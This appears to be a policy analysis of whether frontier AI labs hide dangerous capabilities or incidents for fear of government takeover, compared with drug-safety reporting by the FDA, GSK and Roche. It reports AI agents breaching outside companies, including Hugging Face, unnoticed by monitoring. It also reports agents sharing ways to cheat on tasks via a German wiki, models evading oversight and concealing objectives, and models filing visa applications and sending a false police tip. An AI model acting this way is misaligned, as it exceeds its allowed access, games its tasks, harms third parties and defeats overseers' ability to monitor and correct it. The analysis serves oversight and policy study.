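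A confidential channel to defenders works much better in Ding's example. When labs can choose between a public warning and a confidential one that earns the same outside reward, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. But confidentiality only addresses the fear of rivals learning the news. If the channel leads to a government office, the lab is still informing the one party that can impose a takeover.

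The two motives should therefore lead to different patterns of disclosure. A lab that fears its rivals would tell trusted officials more than it tells the public, while a lab that fears the government would withhold the result from both, because officials can read whatever the lab publishes.

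## What labs have disclosed and what they have held back

The labs' published declarations of dangerous capabilities did not become rarer, vaguer or later after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in February 2026 and the Commerce Department suspended the company's models in June, as they should have if fear of the government made labs hide such capabilities. Less than three months after the suspension, OpenAI made the most serious declaration in its history. The labs have been less open about incidents, in which a model did something harmful or forbidden. OpenAI reportedly kept one quiet for weeks, but the available accounts of its reasons contain little about government takeover.

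### The threshold declarations

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. This was a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but "clearly ruling out" the danger was no longer possible. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology while conceding that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

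The table lists the first declarations and the most informative later ones, with the two government actions marked.

| Date | Lab and model | What the lab declared |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out its threshold for biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction |
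| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the threshold for AI research, though harder to rule out than before |
| *Late February 2026* | | *The Pentagon moves to exclude Anthropic* |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Withheld from the public because of its hacking ability |
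| *June 2026* | | *Export controls suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5* |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Met the Critical threshold |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as reaching the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below the higher threshold, for novel weapons |

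Anthropic kept publishing alarming findings after the Pentagon acted. It announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on June 4 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. That warning came eight days before the suspension and is directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

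A steady flow of declarations is only weak evidence that labs are honest, because models also became more capable and outsiders can't count how many thresholds labs crossed. Suppose labs crossed four thresholds in the nine months before February 2026 and declared all four, then crossed ten in the next nine months and declared six. Declarations would have risen by half, even though labs hid 40% of the thresholds they crossed in the second period.

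The labs' declarations have become more direct. In 2025 the labs wrote of precaution and of what they could not rule out, but in September 2026 OpenAI stated that Astra had met OpenAI's threshold. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI also reported a substantial decline in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehavior. That finding gives officials a reason to worry about the model, and OpenAI published it during the launch.

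The rules behind Anthropic's declarations have loosened, but most of the loosening came before the government acted. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, says the company replaced quantitative thresholds with more qualitative ones in October 2024. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and a year later to 1.7. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum the same day and acted on it three days later. The designation can't have caused that change, though the two sides had been arguing over terms for months. The commentary attributes the changes to money, noting that each step came at a higher valuation.

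Delay is the hardest of the three to compare, because labs rarely publish the date when staff first saw a worrying result. OpenAI took less than a month to go from publicly doubting that Astra was below the Critical level to declaring that it had reached it. Nobody outside the company knows how long staff had suspected this before OpenAI made its doubts public. Labs also published late before either government action. In March 2025, for example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. A late document in 2026 would therefore not by itself be evidence that a lab feared Washington.

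The Astra declaration is the best evidence against the hypothesis, but OpenAI was preparing to release the model. Customers, rivals and government testers would soon have been able to measure its hacking ability and could easily have exposed a false classification. A model that a lab keeps to itself is a harder test of the lab's honesty.

At a briefing in September, Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He added that, judging from recent incidents, the evaluations labs publish before a release may not represent how they have actually used the model. Chan's concern was that labs may miss dangerous capabilities, and he did not attribute this to fear of the government. Labs may run new models with few checks because it is faster.

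Under-detection would be hardest to notice when a lab finds that a model is below a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biology, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

### Who made the 2026 incidents public

A model can cross a capability threshold without ever misbehaving, and even a weak model can cause an embarrassing incident. But some incidents reveal what a model can do, as when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and a lab that hides one of these also hides evidence of its model's abilities.

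| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Whom the lab told | Who made it public | How officials responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Hugging Face had detected it by July 16 | EU authorities | Hugging Face on July 16; OpenAI admitted its role on July 21 | California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May and June 2026 | Outside researchers in late August; OpenAI earlier, on a date it has not given | The European Commission, on an undisclosed date | The researchers and Reuters on September 4 | Members of Congress complained of unanswered questions |
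| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August 2026 | By October | The federal government | Anthropic, in October | The White House task force demanded immediate disclosure |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | Philadelphia police, in early October | Anthropic, in October | Police criticized the delay |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. Gioino writes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, and that its later report showed its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had also breached a second company, which Axios names as Modal Labs. Soon after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena listed open questions, including how OpenAI detected the breach and how quickly it alerted those affected.

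OpenAI admitted its role within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, although it arguably had no duty under state law to report the breach. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI also notified EU authorities, who can fine it. Sam Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The admission counts in OpenAI's favor, but less so because Hugging Face was already investigating.

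By the end of July Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own tests. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company's stock market filing in October went further, disclosing that four models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems and that one of them had changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

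### The wiki incident

The clearest case of silence is OpenAI's handling of its agents' activity on a German wiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, in May and June 2026. The agents used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks.

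Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned researcher, found the edits in late August. They were searching the open web for signs of rogue agents, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). They had no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems. Reuters published the story on September 4, based on their research and two people familiar with the matter, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

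Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the incident. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that company officials learned of it "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the company knew before that breach, partly because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on the wiki just before the activity stopped. Such visits show that someone at OpenAI looked at the wiki, but not what they understood or whether senior staff heard about it. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the incident.

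Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Nolan reports that OpenAI denied any of its lawyers had done so, but that denial doesn't cover executives who aren't lawyers. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI excluded the wiki from the material that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could examine when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. If he is right, OpenAI withheld relevant evidence from the investigators it had invited.

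On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, though it would not say when the report arrived. But OpenAI had refused to answer two members of the U.S. House, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, who had written after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe.

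The law probably explains the difference. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, while OpenAI had no obligation to answer a letter from two members of Congress. Even the European duty is unclear, because *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the code OpenAI signed sets no deadline for this kind of event. If OpenAI reported to the Commission only after Reuters called, the report is weak evidence of its willingness to tell regulators.

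OpenAI explained that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions. It wrote that labs should share incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". Two days later Stan made a similar criticism, that OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld instances of them. The company had told the public that Astra sometimes tried to evade oversight while still withholding a real example of its agents getting around their limits.

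On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing model misalignment, along with six reports on model behavior from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. On September 26 OpenAI disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months. Publicity had changed the company's practice, at least for a while.

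OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence about how it reports capabilities. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of OpenAI on this matter, concedes that later events also showed any new ability seen in the wiki. OpenAI withheld an embarrassing incident in August and declared a Critical capability on September 1. A lab that mainly feared takeover would have had more reason to disclose the incident and withhold the capability, since the capability gives a government much better grounds to act.

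### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

Anthropic reported both of its own cases, one of them late. In one case, a model that was supposed to fill out a practice form filed visa applications. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In the other, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer.

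Police objected that the false tip took roughly two months to detect and report, but almost all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic then took something like a week or two to report it, which is slow for a false tip to the police but does not look like concealment. In the wiki case, OpenAI knew for weeks and said nothing in public. A faster reporting deadline would have helped there, but it would have done almost nothing about the tip, where the failure was in monitoring.

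Anthropic made these disclosures in October, after the government had excluded it from Pentagon work and suspended two of its models, so it should have feared exclusion more than any other lab. It still told the federal government that its model had filed applications on a federal website. Anthropic was not entirely free to stay silent, because the applications were in the State Department's records and the company had been committed since June to sharing information about misuse and jailbreaks. That commitment did not clearly cover a model acting on its own, so Anthropic disclosed at least somewhat more than it was obliged to.

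In these four cases officials responded with criticism, questions and a demand for faster disclosure, which is much milder than the June suspension. Labs may have learned that an incident leads to brief bad press, but that they can lose a powerful model as a product if its safeguards have a gap. That would encourage candor about incidents without reducing the worry about capabilities.

GovAI points out that the public heard about the recent incidents from outside researchers, hacked companies, government evaluators and the labs themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. Incidents that leave traces on other people's computers are therefore fairly likely to be discovered.

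### The OpenAI dismissals

Outsiders would learn of a dangerous test score mainly from employees, so employees' freedom to talk matters. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. In OpenAI's account, an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

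The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's systems. He replied that talking to METR was the job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that what the company said about the dismissals might have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

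The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can have real rules about confidential information and researchers can break them while doing what they believe their job requires. Neither account establishes whether OpenAI would have fired three people for sharing equally sensitive but flattering material.

The dismissals could affect reporting whichever side is right. In the earlier calculation, 35 people knew about a dangerous result, and there was about a 30% chance that at least one would leak it. If the dismissals made each person half as likely to leak, that chance would fall to about 16%. The lab's expected cost of silence would then drop from $3 billion to about $1.6 billion, while reporting would still cost $5 billion.

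The episode suggests a motive other than fear of government takeover. METR is a nonprofit and cannot seize a company or exclude anyone. A company that disciplines staff over what they told METR is protecting its control over information, perhaps for commercial reasons or to avoid bad publicity. METR could in principle pass a finding on to officials, but that worry doesn't appear in either account.

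### What the labs say they fear

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with securities regulators before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that its views on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Anthropic lists investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also names the possible return of export controls and the White House's framework for reviewing models before release.

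Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's S-1 filing covers government takeover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists "possible nationalization" among the filing's political risks. Porcaro wrote two weeks later that the filing may omit the risk that the government seizes control. Both could be right if the filing mentions nationalization in general terms but doesn't describe the scenario Porcaro has in mind, a cheap seizure of two controlling shares.

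In the passages that Stanciuc quotes, Anthropic expects trouble because of its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives". A lab with that fear would lobby more quietly, but it would have no special reason to weaken a biology test. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

Risk factors are also a poor guide to what executives worry about. Lawyers write them, and investors can sue over a danger that a company left out, so it is safest to include everything. Anthropic's risk factors run to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing, by Mills's count. They show that Anthropic has thought about government retaliation, but not that this changed any test or report.

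The same legal pressure produces disclosures that a lab afraid of takeover might prefer to avoid. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". An official looking for a reason to intervene could quote that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thinks the filing plays down the danger because Anthropic wants to sound like as normal a company as possible. The motive he describes is to appeal to investors, who would consider a frightening product a bad investment whatever the government did.

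Executives' public statements fit the hypothesis badly, because people who dreaded any government control would be unlikely to ask for more of it. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with the White House, and that OpenAI had helped word "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for Washington to support an international system for limiting the pace. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. Altman had also raised with Trump the idea of giving the public a stake in the companies.

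The petition is evidence against a general fear of government, but it is weak evidence about whether labs fear being singled out, as Anthropic was. A limit on the whole industry also restrains rivals and may even protect the leader, while a report about one model exposes one company. An executive could sincerely want industry-wide limits and still avoid making such a report.

Insiders who have complained have not mentioned a government takeover. The employees who spoke to Reuters described pressure from executives during a public relations crisis, and the dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Jeffrey Kessler's testimony in July showed what the government wanted labs to fear, but he could not say whether labs feared it, and he did not describe a lab that ran weak tests or hid a capability because it expected the government to take control.

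### Other reasons to stay quiet

Embarrassment is the best explanation for OpenAI's silence about the wiki. The company was already answering for one set of runaway agents when it learned of a second set, or realized the second set was important. Another admission would have made the first look like part of a pattern, just as OpenAI was preparing to launch Astra. Lawmakers were also asking for tighter rules, and OpenAI may have worried about strengthening their case. That would be a fear of government hearings and regulation rather than of a takeover.

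Lawsuits give labs a similar reason to be careful. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor because it records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either. A lab's lawyers could recommend silence on those grounds even if nobody in Washington had mentioned nationalization.

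Trade secrecy explains only some of the omissions. A lab has a good commercial reason to withhold how it elicits a model's best performance, because a rival could copy the method. It would be hard to justify withholding the existence of 15,000 edits on a public website for the same reason.

Competition mainly affects how much labs test. The petition's signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Anthropic concedes in its filing that its models' abilities may advance faster than its capacity to develop and validate safety measures. A lab in that position tests less because it is in a hurry, and the resulting under-detection looks exactly like what fear of takeover would cause. Competition is probably the strongest rival explanation for weak testing, and labs face it every day, unlike takeover.

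Some disclosures are delayed because staff can't yet tell what an agent did, and they may reasonably wait until they can. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records in the Hugging Face case as "super, super unreliable". OpenAI's complaint about missing standards also has some merit, although a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner that the company's agents have taken over the site.

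Labs may also hold back information to avoid scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. That scrutiny can include exclusion, which has been a realistic prospect since June. Fear of the government is therefore one of several motives for holding back, though the others predate it.

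### How to isolate the fear of takeover

No study appears to separate fear of takeover or exclusion from these other motives. A convincing one would need something that varies with the fear but not with the other motives. The June order could make such a study possible because it concerned hacking. If it made labs more cautious about what they found, the effect should be much larger in cybersecurity tests than in biology tests, while competition, lawsuits and embarrassment should affect both.

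Suppose an independent team retested models from before and after June 2026 with the strongest elicitation methods available when the lab ran its own tests, and recorded how far the lab's score fell below the team's. The numbers here are invented.

| Average shortfall in the lab's score | Before June | After June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests | 5 points | 12 points | +7 |
| Biology tests | 5 points | 7 points | +2 |

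The two-point rise in biology would reflect whatever made testing worse in general, such as tighter schedules. Subtracting it leaves five points caused by something specific to cybersecurity. The June order would be the leading explanation, though newer hacking tests may also be harder to run well. With only a handful of frontier labs and a few major models a year, one unusual model could produce the whole difference.

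Retesting can show that a lab under-detected a capability, but not why. To learn that, an investigator would need drafts of a threshold decision and internal documents showing how many test attempts staff proposed, how many of those attempts managers approved, and when each person saw the result. Minutes showing that executives discussed the June order while deciding how hard to test a model would be stronger evidence than any comparison of scores. Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November, which they did, and a subpoena could obtain these records.

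## How drug companies report harm from their own products

Frontier labs report too few dangerous capabilities for anyone to measure how honestly they do it. Drug companies send regulators huge numbers of reports about harm from their own products, so researchers can count the late ones. Regulators rely on these reports for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, because the trials before approval are too small to reveal rare reactions. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

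### One reaction, from the doctor to the regulator

Suppose a patient taking a new diabetes pill is hospitalized with liver failure. The pill's label warns only of raised liver enzymes, a much milder problem. Her doctor suspects the pill and phones the manufacturer on March 1. American doctors report such reactions voluntarily, either to the manufacturer or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. About 85% of reports go to the companies, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015).

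The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the manufacturer to determine whether the reaction is both serious and unexpected. It is serious because the patient was hospitalized, and unexpected because liver failure is more severe than anything on the label. The company therefore has 15 calendar days from the phone call, until March 16, to alert the FDA. It cannot wait to find out whether the pill caused the reaction, because the rule covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". A similar rule for frontier labs would require the imaginary lab to report its score of 66 before deciding what the score meant.

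The company must then investigate and report anything new within another 15 days. It reports less urgent reactions every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. These reports also include an analysis of the recent alerts and a list of what the company has done about them. The company must keep its records, including raw data and letters, for ten years, so it would break the law if it followed a lawyer's advice to put nothing in writing.

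Companies have more discretion over reporting harm found in their own research. If the liver failure had turned up in a study after the drug's approval, the 15-day duty would apply only if the company concluded there was a reasonable possibility that the drug had caused it. Such a study is more like an AI lab's capability test than a doctor's phone call is.

A report is not an admission that the drug caused harm, and the company may deny that it did. The FDA added this disclaimer because it recognized that companies might hold back reports for fear of prosecution or lawsuits (Law Journal Newsletters, 2013). But the protection is narrow. In March 2026 the FDA opened the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a new database that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Expert witnesses for people suing drug companies can search it too, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

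One case of liver failure proves very little. If similar cases accumulate, the FDA can require a stronger warning, restrict who may take the pill, or ban it. The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report or keep records. A company that stays silent therefore risks losing approval, the worst outcome that could follow from an honest report, even if the drug turns out to be safe.

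### How often companies report late

The best evidence on whether drug companies report harm on time is *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015). For the first report of every serious and unexpected reaction that manufacturers sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014, it compares the date the company received the information with the date the FDA did. Of 1,613,079 reports, 9.94% missed the 15-day deadline and 2.47% took more than 180 days, according to Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015).

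Companies were slower to report deaths. The last row of the table follows by subtraction from the published figures.

| When the FDA received the report | Patient died | Patient did not die |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 days | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| After 16 to 90 days | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| After more than 90 days | about 5.3% | about 4.1% |

The gap is small in percentage terms, but companies filed roughly 344,000 death reports over the period, so about 8,500 fewer would have been late if companies had been as prompt with these as with the rest. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other drugs the patient was taking, who had told the company, and whether the report was electronic or on paper (MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* lists the adjustments).

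Ma and colleagues offered an innocent explanation, which is that companies may spend longer checking a report of a death, though the rules don't allow extra time for this. Checking might explain a delay of a few weeks, but it is hard to see why it would take six months. The study didn't measure motive, however, and the delays could come from overworked safety departments rather than deliberate stalling.

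A larger analysis of reports on medical devices found the opposite pattern. BMJ Group describes the analysis, which covered 4.4 million manufacturer reports that companies had 30 days to submit. About 7% of death reports were recorded as late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers, so a few companies can account for much of an industry's delay. The analysis also shows that companies reporting on their own products are not always slower to report deaths.

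Both studies could count only the reports that the FDA received. A company can avoid the deadline by classifying a serious reaction as not serious, or by recording that it learned of the reaction later than it did. Andrews notes that the FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices. Ma and his colleagues therefore thought they had probably underestimated the problem.

About 90% of reports arrived on time even though the FDA did little to punish lateness. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, wrote that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline, and she suggested suspending sales or revoking approval. Companies may report on time because a single report rarely hurts them. The FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, and very few could have affected a drug's future. In the terms of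 the earlier calculation, r is close to zero for a routine report, so even a weak threat of punishment is enough. The same companies could behave quite differently with rare evidence that might end sales of a best-selling drug.

### Doctors stay silent too

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions among patients, then checked how many had appeared in the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. For serious reactions, the median unreported share was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

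Most of the 94% is probably lost before any company hears of the case, so the figure shouldn't be read as a measure of corporate concealment. These systems rely on doctors, nurses and pharmacists to notice a reaction and decide to report it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health workers don't report. Ignorance, such as not knowing what to report or how, appeared in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes lack of time, in 85%. Fear of a lawsuit appeared in 29% of the studies, and in those an average of about 20% of respondents had that fear.

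People with almost nothing to lose by reporting still fail to do it most of the time, because it takes effort and they aren't sure the case counts. The same could easily be true of an engineer at a frontier lab who sees an odd result. Staff silence is therefore weak evidence that they fear the government or anyone else, and a short form that clearly defines what to report might bring in more reports than legal protection would.

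### GSK and the missing Avandia data

In 2012 the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to plead guilty to failing to report safety data about Avandia, a top-selling diabetes drug it made. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the company left data out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. The missing data included results from studies done after the drug was approved, and data on two studies GSK did because European regulators were worried about Avandia's effect on the heart.

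The department credited a long investigation by several federal agencies but did not say who first noticed the gap. The settlement included four whistleblower lawsuits, but they concerned how GSK sold other drugs.

GSK paid most of the $3 billion for other conduct, including promoting drugs for unapproved uses. The criminal fine for the missing data was $242.6 million, about 8% of the total. GSK paid another $657 million over claims that it had misled doctors about Avandia's safety. GSK's owners kept the company, which signed a five-year agreement that let it take back bonuses from executives if they or their subordinates committed serious misconduct.

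Critics believe GSK had known of the danger for years. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a trial, completed in 1999, that found more heart problems with Avandia than with a competing drug, and accuses the company of failing to warn regulators. The FDA severely restricted Avandia in 2010 but lifted the special restrictions in 2013, after concluding that the drug did not raise the risk to the heart. GSK had committed a crime by withholding data about a danger that the regulator later decided did not exist. A reporting duty has to cover unconfirmed dangers, because the regulator needs the data to find out whether they are real. A lab that "cannot rule out" a capability is in much the same position as GSK was with its heart studies.

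GSK's penalties for Avandia come to about $900 million, close to the $1 billion penalty in the earlier calculation. That penalty made staying silent worse than reporting only for a company with less than $15 billion at stake. Many drugs may fall below that threshold, but a leading frontier lab would have more at stake.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* reports that three manufacturers other than GSK paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four other drugs, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. The study chose drugs for the severity of their reactions, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. It does suggest that the worst failures involve drugs with a great deal at stake, where companies have the strongest motive to hide harm.

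### Roche and the unread reports

In early 2012 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) made a routine inspection of the UK headquarters of Roche, a Swiss drug company. During the inspection Roche identified about 80,000 reports that it had never checked for suspected drug reactions, according to the European Medicines Agency. They included reports of 15,161 deaths.

The number of deaths probably overstates the harm. The reports came from an American program that helped patients with insurance and shipments of medicine, and its staff recorded every death among participants, whatever the cause. Many of the patients could have died of the diseases they were being treated for. But Roche could not have known that without reading the reports. In 2013 its American subsidiary Genentech found about 1.2 million more records from the same program.

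Manufacturing Chemist's *Regulators probe Roche over drug safety reporting* (2012) reported Roche's statement that the errors were not intentional. The outcome is consistent with that statement. European officials reviewed the additional data and found no important new safety concerns. The European Commission could have fined Roche up to 5% of its annual EU sales, or as much as $685 million according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. It closed the case without penalty in December 2017 because it was satisfied with the company's corrections. Roche still had to clear the backlog and go through five years of investigation.

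GSK's failure was under-reporting, while Roche's was closer to under-detection, because those files could have contained evidence of a danger that no one at the company knew about. Inspectors found the problem, which a search for lies would have missed, because they were examining how Roche handled safety information. European law let them fault the system itself.

The case also shows how companies can become less candid when a safety inspection turns into a prosecution. The MHRA inspected Roche again in late 2013, after the penalty case had begun, and passed what it learned to the officials handling that case. Roche sued, arguing that the inspectors should have warned it so that it could take legal advice and consider using its right to silence. *Roche Registration Ltd, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State* (Carr, 2014) records the company's account that it normally approached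 routine inspections with "deferential co-operation and openness", partly in the hope of a kinder report. The Court of Appeal ruled that the inspection was lawful (Monckton Chambers, *Medicines Regulator’s Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal*).

Roche made this argument afterward, through its lawyers, and it had answered the inspectors' questions. Even so, it said in court that it might have told the regulator less if it had known how the regulator would use the answers. Frontier labs have a more obvious reason for the same worry, because CAISI belongs to the department that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

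### Finding harm without asking the company

GSK and Roche both held information that the regulator lacked. A 2007 law required the FDA to build its own system to look for harm from drugs, and that system, Sentinel, fully launched in February 2016. Its partners, such as health insurers, already have patients' billing and medical records and keep them on their own computers. The FDA sends a question, each partner runs the analysis on its own data, and only results without patients' identities go back to Sentinel's operations center, as the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains.

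In the diabetes pill example, the FDA could ask each partner how many patients were hospitalized with liver failure within six months of starting the new pill, and how many within six months of starting an older one. If the combined totals were 60 out of 200,000 for the new pill and 20 out of 200,000 for the old one, the FDA would learn that the rate was three times as high with the new pill, without a report from any doctor or the manufacturer.

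The comparison might still mislead. Doctors may have given the new pill to sicker patients, and a billing code describes an illness only crudely. The FDA also has to decide which harm to look for, so Sentinel works best for dangers somebody already suspects. Doctors' reports remain useful for finding unexpected harms.

Sentinel should make manufacturers less inclined to stay silent about harm, because it raises the chance that the harm will be discovered. It is unclear whether it has had this effect. Ma's data end in mid-2014, before the full system opened.

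### Where labs differ from drug companies

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA has approved it as safe and effective, so it gains nothing by skipping the early tests. After approval, the company must keep written procedures for finding and evaluating adverse reactions, and inspectors can check whether it follows them. American state laws on AI set no comparable standard for labs' tests. Inspections like those of the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, could be adapted to AI labs fairly easily. An inspector could ask a lab for its elicitation procedures and its unread test logs without having to prove that anyone hid a result.

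Far more people outside the company also witness harm from a drug than witness dangerous capabilities in an AI model. The FDA's database held 32.8 million reports on the day the new system opened, about half of them originally from health professionals and half from consumers, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*. A manufacturer that withholds a report knows that the patient, the family, the doctor and the insurer all know part of what happened. An AI lab's customers can play a similar role, as Amazon did with Fable 5, but they never see a model that the lab doesn't release.

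A bad report also has milder consequences for drug companies, usually a new warning on the label, a restriction, or at worst the loss of one product. The closest equivalent for a lab is exclusion, such as the June suspension. The GSK and Roche cases involved nothing like a takeover, because the companies' owners stayed in control throughout. But the difference is partly due to company size. A large drug company can lose one medicine and still earn money from the others, while a lab may earn most of its income from a single family of models. A small firm with only one drug has nearly as much to fear from the FDA as a lab has from the Commerce Department, and the published averages don't separate such firms from large ones.

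The biggest difference between a drug reaction and a dangerous AI capability is that the reaction has already happened to somebody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after release, much like the one for drugs. Such a system suits events like the false police tip, which had a victim and a date. It would not record a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but has not yet done so. The California report also argued that policy should draw on prediction and adversarial testing as well as observed harm, and before a disaster, prediction and testing are the only evidence available about dangerous capabilities.

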